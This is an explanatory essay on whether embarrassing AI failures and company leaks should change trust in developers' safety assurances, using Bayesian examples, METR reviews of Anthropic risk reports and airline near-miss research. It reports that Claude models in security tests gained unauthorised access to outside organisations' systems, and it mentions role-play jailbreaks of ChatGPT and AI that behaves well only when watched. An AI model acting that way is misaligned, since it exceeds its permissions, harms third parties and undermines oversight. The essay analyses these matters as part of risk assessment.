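# Do Embarrassing AI Failures Change Trust in Developers' Safety Assurances?

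## What are trivial AI failures and high-stakes safety assurances?

A trivial AI failure is a public, embarrassing error by an AI product or its maker that does little or no harm. For example, a chatbot might miscount the letters in a word, or a company might leave unpublished files where strangers can read them. The same companies give the public and governments safety assurances, which are claims that the risk of catastrophe from their AI is acceptably low, or that their safeguards keep it that way. Such catastrophes include attacks with biological weapons that an AI helped to make, and AI systems escaping human control. Safeguards are measures for preventing serious harm, such as filters on dangerous answers, monitoring, security around the model, or rules on when to release it.

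These blunders make some people less worried about catastrophe, because they conclude that the AI is too stupid to be dangerous, and others more worried, because they conclude that nobody should trust its maker with anything dangerous. Both groups may think less of the company. No known study has followed the whole path from a blunder to a changed belief about catastrophe, so any answer has to draw on evidence about parts of it.

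### Errors by products

In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews, short AI-written answers, to its search results in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that one answer recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Another described rocks as a good dietary source of minerals. In its blog post *AI Overviews*, Google traced the glue answer to jokes on discussion forums and the rocks answer to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages address the question. The system had found a relevant page but presented a joke as advice. Google made more than a dozen technical changes and said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

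Letter counting is the most familiar error of this type. *Blueberry Hill* (Healy, 2025) describes GPT-5's trouble counting the b's in "blueberry" when OpenAI released the model in August 2025. A student of Healy's asked the same question and got the right answer. Healy objected mostly to the marketing, arguing that a company that advertises PhD-level expertise should expect ridicule when its model cannot spell. These errors occur partly because language models process text in chunks, usually several letters long, rather than letter by letter. *GPT-5 a legitimate PhD level expert in anything that sucks at spelling* (Sherwood News) contrasts spelling with mathematics and code, where the rules are stricter and the training examples more consistent.

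The best-documented case from 2026 began in February, when a Mastodon user told four chatbots that the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. All four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models through the software company Opper. Asked once, 42 answered "walk". Asked ten times each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Wunderlich also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". That is better than most of the models, but well short of the near-unanimity the jokes assumed.

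Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for the cause by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in tests of seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. As the distance grew, the models' preference for walking declined along the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The need to bring the car shifted the curve but did not override the effect of distance. The six models that failed did not switch to driving until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

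The same team tested ten models on pairs of questions, one with a hidden requirement and one without. All ten assumed a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. So a model can get the car wash question right through a general habit of caution, or because it has seen the question before. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, said the viral version no longer works because models have learned it. The disappearance of a famous error is therefore weak evidence that the underlying weakness has gone.

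### Slips by companies

Some trivial failures involve no AI output. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them. The files were in the company's website publishing system (CMS), which made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Most were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of a new model. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model and called it a "step change" in capability. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" for the exposure and said that its own AI tools had played no part.

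Four days later Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its AI programming tool, and included a debugging file that led to the tool's original source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the leak exposed over 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, and programmers made more than 40,000 copies before Anthropic took the package down. An earlier version had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

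Anthropic described the second March leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the process rather than any individual, citing a "manual deploy step that should have been better automated" (ITPro, *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*). Roy Paz, a security researcher, told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that large companies usually require several checks before code goes out, but that here "a single misconfiguration or misclick" seemed to have been enough to cause the leak. Paz also thought that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards to save time, which Anthropic denied.

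The leak of half a million lines of Anthropic's code counts as trivial under this definition because no member of the public suffered a known injury or loss, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained AI itself) did not leak. It still had consequences for Anthropic, since competitors saw unreleased features and lawmakers took an interest. The definition excludes more serious incidents, such as those in the summer of 2026 when AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

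### How often current models fail at easy tasks

Viral examples are a poor guide to how often AI models fail, because people share only the failures. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), provides a better guide, with 544 new questions modelled on errors that had spread on social media. Each had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

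The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper's stricter measure groups each original question with three close variants and estimates how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
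| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, the weakest of the 18) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Part of the drop occurs because small error rates compound. If the errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell at random, its 97.8% success rate would give sixteen straight successes only about 70% of the time. It reached 92.4% because it misses the same few questions nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed, and half from questions that it sometimes missed.

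These figures overstate how often an ordinary user would meet such mistakes, because the test includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The questions are also a little harder than they look. A lone human rater, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. But people did best on questions about pictures, while errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

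AI succeeds at some tasks that people find hard and fails at some that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged capabilities. Kelly and colleagues compare the miscounted mugs with a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Failure at counting would be good evidence that a person would fail at number theory, but it is not good evidence that a current AI would. However, the mug test does not measure safeguards, and a score on it is very different from the probability that a filter will block weapons advice.

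### What a safety assurance consists of

A developer rarely makes its assurance in one sentence. It spreads the claim over several documents, and the usual parts are these:

- A safety framework states in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the developer must then have in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example.
- A system card comes out with a model and reports how it did on safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 stated that the company was treating the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, and had switched on the matching safeguards.
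- A risk report argues from the tests and safeguards to an overall level of risk, as Anthropic did in its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.
- In an outside review, someone other than the developer checks the argument. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a review of that pilot report.

People mocked GPT-5 over "blueberry" while OpenAI was treating the same model as one that might help people make weapons.

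Trust in these documents depends on three beliefs: how capable the AI is, how well the safeguards work, and whether the developer is honest. A person's credence in each (how probable they think it is, from 0 to 1) can change without the others changing. An assurance about a weak model can rest almost entirely on its weakness, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon needs no filter on weapons advice. That argument stops working as models improve. Nolan noted that by March 2026 Anthropic already classed its strongest released model as dangerous in cybersecurity. Any assurance on that subject therefore had to rely on safeguards. The developer's honesty matters in both cases, since outsiders see much of the evidence only through the developer.

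The leaks bear mainly on the belief about safeguards. Trust researchers distinguish competence violations, breaches of trust that people blame on lack of skill, from integrity violations, which people blame on dishonesty or bad motives. Calling the leaks "human error" admits only a competence violation, the less serious of the two. If Anthropic had concealed the leaks or lied about their extent, the belief about honesty would have been at stake too.

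### The capability inference and the control inference

The capability inference is the conclusion, drawn from a trivial failure, that the AI is too weak to be dangerous. Margolis makes this inference explicitly in *Relax, humans! Here's why I find ChatGPT reassuringly stupid*. Margolis asked several chatbots how many blades of grass grow on a football pitch and got answers from 150 million to 140 billion, compared with a desk-calculator estimate of 1.4 to 2.1 billion. Margolis writes that the case that AI might wipe out humanity remains unconvincing until AI can do that calculation correctly.

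The example is weaker than it looks, because several of the chatbots came close to Margolis's own figure, and ChatGPT, which gave the most extreme answer, gave a far lower one when asked again. Margolis still drew a conclusion about AI in general. This is an example of spillover, in which the failure of one product, firm or industry changes trust in another. Jagged capabilities are a deeper problem for the argument, because they mean that failing at an easy task doesn't predict failing at a dangerous one.

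People make the control inference when they conclude from a trivial failure that the developer cannot control its AI or run its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* came close to it, saying that the leak "deepens questions about operational security" at a company that sells itself on safety. Ratner's *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* quotes an anonymous Hacker News commenter who made the full inference, writing that a safety-first lab could not secure its own publishing process, "but sure, let's trust them with AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas). Examples like these show that some people make the inference, but not how many.

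Product errors and company slips correspond only loosely to the capability and control inferences, respectively. Google tested AI Overviews extensively before launch, including with teams trying to provoke bad answers, and the glue answer still got through. A critic could fairly call that a failure of control. The capability inference makes the assurance that "the risk is low" more believable, though for a reason unflattering to developers, while the control inference makes it less believable. Polling people only on whether they trust AI companies will not show which inference they are making.

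The control inference depends on what risk researchers call signal value, which is how much an event seems to reveal about future danger, apart from the harm it did. If Anthropic protects its model weights with separate and much stricter controls than its website drafts and software packages, the March leaks reveal little about the security of the weights. If the same habits govern all of these, and only luck kept something worse out of the package, the second leak was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, but they can still ask for the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a leak if the company's serious safeguards are weak, divided by its probability if they are sound.

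## What should a trivial failure change in an observer's beliefs?

A likelihood ratio fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is shortest when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. If an observer gives a 0.70 probability that a developer's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate, the odds that they are inadequate are 0.30 to 0.70, or 3 to 7. The numbers here and below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

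### Why a leak should count for more than a silly answer

Suppose the developer's chatbot gives a ridiculous answer in public, and the probability of this is 0.8 if the safeguards are adequate and 0.9 if they are not. Both probabilities are high because a popular chatbot answers a vast number of questions, and a filter on weapons advice doesn't stop silly answers about other topics. They differ slightly because a company that rushes its products may rush its safety work too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. The odds of inadequate safeguards therefore rise from 3:7 to 3.375:7, and credence in the safeguards falls only slightly, from 0.70 to about 0.67.

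Suppose instead that the company leaks its own source code, and that the probability of such a slip is 0.1 if the safeguards are adequate and 0.3 if they are not. Both numbers are lower than before, but the ratio between them is 3. The odds that the safeguards are inadequate therefore rise to 9 to 7, and the observer's credence that they are adequate falls from 0.7 to about 0.44, so the observer should now think they are probably inadequate.

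This result depends on the ratio of 3, and reasonable people can disagree about that number. Someone who thinks different staff, with different rules, guard the model weights might put the ratio at 1.5, which leaves credence in the safeguards at 0.61. Someone who thinks the same habits are common across the whole company might put it at 10, which lowers credence to 0.19. Accident records from other industries are evidence about which estimate is closer.

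The size of the drop also depends on where the observer starts. With a ratio of 3, an admirer of the company who starts at 0.95 should drop to about 0.86, and a critic who starts at 0.30 should drop to about 0.13. An admirer who barely reacts to a leak is therefore not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

Repeated slips are harder to assess. Anthropic leaked the code of its programming tool in February 2025 and again in March 2026. Multiplying the odds against by 3 for each leak would lower credence from 0.70 to about 0.21, but this treats the leaks as independent. If one badly designed step in the release process caused both, the second leak is weaker evidence about the rest of the company than the first. But Anthropic had over a year to learn from the first leak, and its failure to prevent a second is separate evidence. It isn't obvious which consideration is stronger.

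Under Bayes' rule, observers should also become more confident in a company's safeguards after a period without a slip. If the probability of a slip in a given year is 0.1 with sound safeguards and 0.3 with unsound ones, the probability of a year without one is 0.9 or 0.7, and such a year should raise credence that the safeguards are sound from 0.70 to 0.75. The gain is small because most years pass without a slip in either case. But an observer who loses confidence after every slip and never regains any after a year without one will end up too pessimistic, however good the safeguards are.

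### Danger depends on capability as well as safeguards

So far the calculation covers only trust in safeguards. How worried someone should be also depends on what the AI could do without them. A crude measure is:

perceived danger = c × (1 − s)

An observer's perceived danger is c × (1 − s), where c is the probability they assign to the AI being able to cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and s is the probability they assign to the safeguards holding. If c is 0.5 and s is 0.7, perceived danger is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

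Suppose the observer also makes the capability inference, concluding from the ridiculous answer that the AI is not very capable, so that c falls to 0.3. The company slip gives the observer no reason to think the AI is less capable, so c does not change.

| | c | s | Perceived danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| After the product error | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| After the company slip | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

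After the product error, the observer trusts the safeguards less but is also less worried. "The risk is low" and "our safeguards work" are different assurances, and one failure can make the low risk easier to believe while casting doubt on the safeguards. A developer that treats the two assurances as interchangeable may confuse people about what it has promised.

The product error barely changes s, so a small drop in c, to below about 0.46, is enough to reduce perceived danger. After the company slip, c would have to fall below about 0.27 to have the same effect, and a packaging mistake gives the observer no reason to lower c. News that accompanies the slip may even raise it. After Anthropic exposed its draft announcement in March 2026, it confirmed that the new model was a "step change" in capability. An observer who raised c to 0.6 and lowered s to 0.44 would put perceived danger at about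 0.34, more than double the starting figure.

The formula makes three simplifications. It treats c and s as separate, although a more capable AI may be better at getting around safeguards, in which case s should fall as c rises. It leaves out whether anyone, human or AI, would try to cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that the observer can learn about c and s from what the developer publishes. If a failure revealed that the developer had lied, the observer would have to reconsider both.

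### How evaluators separate the two assurances

Specialists who write and check safety assurances already treat these factors separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (AI acting on goals that its developer did not intend) into eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about the models' inclinations, which the two-factor formula leaves out.

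Anthropic turns to safeguards in Claims 5 and 6, which it words more cautiously than the earlier claims. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but considers harm from pervasive, undiscovered misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. METR (2026) made a similar division in its June progress report, treating capabilities, alignment and monitoring as separate questions.

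METR's review of Anthropic's argument is the clearest case of an expert accepting one assurance and doubting the other. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

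In the formula, METR's reviewers had a low c and an unimpressive s. Their agreement that the risk was low was not an endorsement of the safeguards, though someone who read only that an outside evaluator agreed could easily take it as one. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

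With s fixed, perceived danger rises in direct proportion to c, so an assurance that rests on limited capability weakens as AI improves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on this sort of argument when it agreed that the risk was low partly because of what the model Claude Opus 4 could not do. The argument was harder to make a year later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

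*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models scored too high on its best tests in this area for the tests to show their limits. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, and it had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

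### Testing the capability inference

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known statement of the view that AI is too weak to worry about. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and warned that the problem was urgent. LeCun replied on X that before urgently working out how to control such systems, the field needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He compared Leike's urgency to that of someone in 1925 demanding safety measures for jets that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

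LeCun thinks a cat understands the physical world, remembers, and plans, while language models do these things badly or not at all. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* lend this some support, since most of the errors there came from misread pictures. On this view, a trivial failure is a sign that the AI lacks an ability it would need to take over anything.

AI capabilities are jagged, so an AI that falls below a house cat in one respect can exceed it in others, and "smarter than a house cat" wrongly implies a single scale. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, prioritised information poorly. METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. An observer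 who saw only the misread instructions would have badly underestimated the model.

A few months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that Claude models in four security tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that an AI can have a dangerous skill while lacking many of a cat's abilities.

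Because AI abilities are jagged, at least one of the many people trying to trip up a famous chatbot is almost certain to succeed with any current model, and the public sees that success. If its probability is 0.95 for a dangerous AI and 0.99 for a harmless one, the product error lowers c only from 0.50 to 0.49. Perceived danger then ends up at about 0.16, slightly higher than before the error. For c to fall to 0.3, as in the earlier example, the error would have to be more than twice as likely to come from a harmless AI as from a dangerous one. That might be right for a single question chosen at random, but not for an error found by many people looking for one, so the evidence doesn't justify the reassurance in that example.

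A better argument for the capability inference concerns reliability. A plan to cause a catastrophe would probably have many steps, and small error rates compound. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time. Frequent silly mistakes would then be relevant because they are a sign of general unreliability.

This argument has some force, but the 13% overstates it, because AI agents can check their work and retry a failed step. Whoever is behind the plan may also get to run it more than once. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. Retrying doesn't help if the first failure alerts the defenders, but then safety depends on somebody watching as well as on the limits of the AI's capability.

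METR's case for low risk is also a capability argument, but it avoids most of these problems because it starts from relevant tasks. METR judged from its software tests and a small amount of information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Failure at such projects is evidence about whether AI could take over AI research, while failure to count coffee mugs is little or no evidence about it. LeCun's conclusion might have been right about the models of 2024, and METR's reviewers reached a milder version of it about those of mid-2026, but trivial failures add little support to either conclusion.

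An AI that an observer correctly judges to be weak can still do great harm if someone misuses it or gives it the wrong job. A person who misuses an AI brings their own goals and plans, so the AI need only supply what they lack. People can also trust a weak system too much. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The system was much stupider than any chatbot, but it was dangerous because of its place in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

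For dangers like this one, the capability inference is backwards. An embarrassing error shows that the AI is unreliable, and an unreliable AI is more dangerous than a reliable one when people have already given it an important job. The error should therefore lower c for a scenario in which AI outwits humanity and raise it for one in which AI misreads a radar screen. The error might also do some good if it makes people less willing to give AI such jobs, but we would need experiments to find out whether it does.

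### Testing the control inference

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the classic statement of the control inference in an essay published in December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users had quickly found ways to make the chatbot produce racist remarks and instructions for making drugs, often by asking it to play a role. Little of this did any harm. Alexander argued that OpenAI had tried hard to prevent such outputs and failed, and that even if readers cared little about these outputs, it was perhaps a bad thing that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs".

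The argument has three steps. First, OpenAI badly wanted to avoid the failure, so it is evidence of the company's ability and not just its effort. Second, OpenAI's main method was to have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the ones they liked, and Alexander reported that the researchers involved admitted they had no better method ready for smarter AIs. Third, the method corrects failures after they occur, which is tolerable for a chatbot that says something offensive, but not for an AI whose first serious failure would be a disaster, or for one clever enough to behave well only while people are watching.

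How much a trivial failure should change an observer's beliefs depends partly on how hard the developer was trying to prevent it. Google had tested AI Overviews for bad answers, so the glue recipe is some evidence of the limits of its control. OpenAI probably hadn't made letter counting a priority, so the miscounted b's are much weaker evidence. The leaks fall in between, because Anthropic certainly wanted to keep its source code private but presumably cares more about protecting its model weights.

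Alexander and LeCun disagree less than their tones suggest. Alexander, who was worried about much smarter future AIs, could have accepted that ChatGPT was no threat to anyone. LeCun thought nobody knew how to build a superintelligent AI, and so could have accepted that nobody knew how to control one. They disagree about timing. LeCun expects safety methods to be developed along with the designs they apply to, as they were with jets. Alexander saw companies building stronger AIs with a method they knew would not be good enough.

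The main objection to the control inference is that safeguards against catastrophic risks differ in kind from those against offensive output. Training a model never to be offensive means controlling its behaviour on every subject. Blocking help with biological weapons is a narrower task, and a developer can add filters and monitoring that don't depend on the model behaving well. A company might therefore be competent at blocking weapons help even if it is bad at preventing offensive output. This objection is fair for the evidence from 2022, and it is why the likelihood ratio of a product error should stay close to 1.

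However, the objection holds only if developers run the narrower safeguards well, and their record is mixed. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier, an automatic filter of the sort used to block weapons advice, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. As a result, the company raised its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A gap in one filter need not leave the whole system open if other layers cover it. But this failure happened in one of the safeguards, so observers don't have to guess how it relates to them, and it should move s by more than any number of leaked web pages.

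The security incidents also show that a clerical error, such as a wrong setting, can remove a barrier between a capable AI and the outside world. The tests ran in an environment built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A wrong setting had also exposed Anthropic's unpublished files in March. The settings were in different systems, one of them not Anthropic's own, so this doesn't prove a common cause.

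Not everyone who reads about such mistakes should lose trust. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, reports trusting Anthropic more after the company disclosed its mistakes, which included letting unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who already assumes that every AI company makes serious errors learns that this one found and published some of its own, which is more likely at a company with working safeguards than at one without. A reader who had assumed that there were no such errors would be right to lose trust.

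Observers can also draw the control inference without trivial failures. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, bases it on developers' own admissions. It quotes Leike and Ilya Sutskever, writing for OpenAI in 2023, that the field had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. This is much better evidence about superintelligence than a leaked package or a rude chatbot, because it comes from people who had worked on the problem and had commercial reasons to sound more confident. An observer who already accepts it can learn little more about controlling superintelligence from trivial failures, though they may still show how well a company guards its current models.

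## Do small failures predict large ones?

The control inference assumes that small and large failures have common causes, so a company prone to one is prone to the other. AI has not produced the catastrophes that would test this assumption, but airlines and oil refineries have decades of records of both mishaps and disasters. In those records, the total number of small failures is a poor guide to disasters, but small failures of the same kind as the disaster are often a warning.

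### Minor events and deaths on American airlines

In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Alexander Wang asked whether airlines with more minor mishaps also had a higher risk of passenger deaths. In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had compared airlines by their accidents and incidents without separating out the fatal ones. The argument for counting them together is that luck partly determines whether an event is fatal, and that minor events are common enough to give steadier statistics.

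Barnett and Wang measured death risk as the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die on it. They counted each crash as the fraction of passengers killed, so a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2, and divided the total by the number of flights. They then correlated each major US airline's death risk with its rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and these would be well above zero if minor events were a good warning of deaths.

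| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so the airlines with more minor events had, if anything, a lower death risk. *Up Where We Belong* (Barnett, 1997) had already pointed out that, oddly, the measure gets worse when the most trivial events are left out, a change that ought to improve it.

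Minor events and the risk of death also moved in opposite directions over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per flight doubled on the big domestic airlines, while the death risk fell by a factor of three. Barnett (2007) reports in *Measure for Measure* that crashes that killed most of the passengers became eight times rarer over the same period.

These correlations don't show that minor accidents make an airline safer. Barnett and Wang gave neither the number of airlines nor a significance test, but only airlines with revenue above $1 billion a year counted as major, and there were probably about ten. With ten airlines, a correlation of −0.34 is far from statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation stronger than about 0.63 in either direction.

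Fatal crashes are also so rare that an airline's death risk over six years depends mostly on luck. An airline that averages one fatal accident a decade has about a 54% chance of having none in a period as long as the table's, and an airline twice as dangerous has a 29% chance. In Barnett and Wang's figures for the old national airlines from 1987 to 1996, which weight each crash by the share of passengers it killed, USAir accounted for over half of the death toll. Yet they calculated an 11% probability that luck alone would give some airline a share that large. In the previous decade USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of its rivals', and none of its passengers died in an accident in the three years after the study period. If an airline's past crashes predict its future crashes so poorly, its minor mishaps probably don't predict them much better.

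The way people count events can also produce a negative correlation. The table includes only nonfatal events, so it leaves out any emergency in which a passenger dies. An airline whose crews are good at saving damaged planes will therefore have more nonfatal accidents and fewer deaths. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba without killing anyone. Barnett noted that this counts as an accident in the statistics, although many people found it more reassuring than horrifying.

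The number of known failures also depends on how readily people report them. An airline that encourages its staff to report small errors will record more of them than one that doesn't, and may well be safer. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), a government audit, examined a rise of more than 50% in reported errors by air traffic controllers in a single year. The FAA attributed most of the rise to new reporting programmes. The auditors concluded that part of the rise reflected a real increase in errors, but that the FAA had no accurate baseline to compare it with. Ranking AI companies by their known mistakes presents the same difficulty, because a company that looks for its mistakes and publishes them will have more known ones.

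In the airline figures, a simple count of minor events failed to identify the dangerous airlines, even among companies flying similar planes under the same rules, though this doesn't show that minor events are harmless or reassuring. An AI company's silly chatbot answers and leaked files have less in common with a catastrophe than an aborted take-off has with a crash, so there is little reason to expect a count of them to be a better predictor.

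### Which minor events are warnings

*Airlines as Baseball Players*, a later talk by Barnett, proposed a better use for minor events, borrowing a method that the Oakland Athletics used to evaluate baseball players. Each event gets a weight based on how often very similar events have killed people. Suppose that 2% of the most serious near-collisions on runways end in a deadly collision, and that such a collision kills half the passengers on the airliner involved. Each near-collision then counts as 1% of a crash that kills every passenger, and a year with seven of them counts as 7% of such a crash, even if nobody was hurt.

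Barnett and three students applied this method to about 5,000 accidents and incidents from 1994 to 2008. On the actual record, 1999 looked almost twenty times safer than 1995, with a death risk of 1 in 129 million flights against 1 in 6.6 million. After the adjustment for luck, the two years were about equally dangerous, at 1 in 5.8 million and 1 in 6.3 million. Minor events were informative here because the method distinguished dangerous near-collisions from trivial mishaps.

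The method needs a history of disasters to set its weights. No scheduled American airliner had a midair collision between 1994 and 2008, though there were 65 critical near-collisions. Barnett doubted that anyone seriously believed the risk was zero, but admitted that any other number would be hard to defend. The problem is severe for AI because nobody can look up what fraction of leaks or filter failures end in catastrophe, so people have to argue about the likelihood ratio instead of calculating it.

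On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter route ran directly beneath the path of landing airliners, and nothing in its design kept helicopters and airliners apart. The magazine *Flying* reported that there had been more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial planes at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration had this sort of data and did not act on it in time.

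These near misses were a much better warning than a general count of mishaps at the airport would have been, because they involved the same route, types of aircraft and missing separation as the crash. The FAA overlooked them partly because it reviewed most of them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes Price, who presented findings to the board, as saying "the pattern was missed." Price also told the board that managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

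In 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided a crash from the same cause. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry.

Cases like these make near misses look more predictive than they are, because investigators start from a disaster and look backwards. Reagan National had thousands of near misses before the collision. Nobody could have used them to predict when it would happen, but the FAA could have seen from them that the route was dangerous, which was enough to justify changing it.

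### What airlines learn from near misses

Outsiders may learn more from how a company reacts to a small failure than from the failure itself. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each US airline with its own record at other times between 1990 and 2007, so that permanent differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

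Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a recognised category that had caused accidents before. Otherwise they tended to treat a lucky escape as a success. For example, pilots had made steep, fast "slam dunk" landings at Burbank in California without an accident, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines crew tried one, and their plane went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station.

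Near misses are hard to interpret, even for people who take them seriously. In one month of surveillance data from four airports, aircraft at Atlanta came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times, compared with five times at Memphis. But Atlanta had far more traffic, and the rate at Memphis was more than three times higher, at about 30 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with 8 at Atlanta. It is also unclear whether the higher rate means more danger. Madsen and colleagues asked whether the busier airport in such comparisons was closer to a disaster or simply better at keeping planes close together safely.

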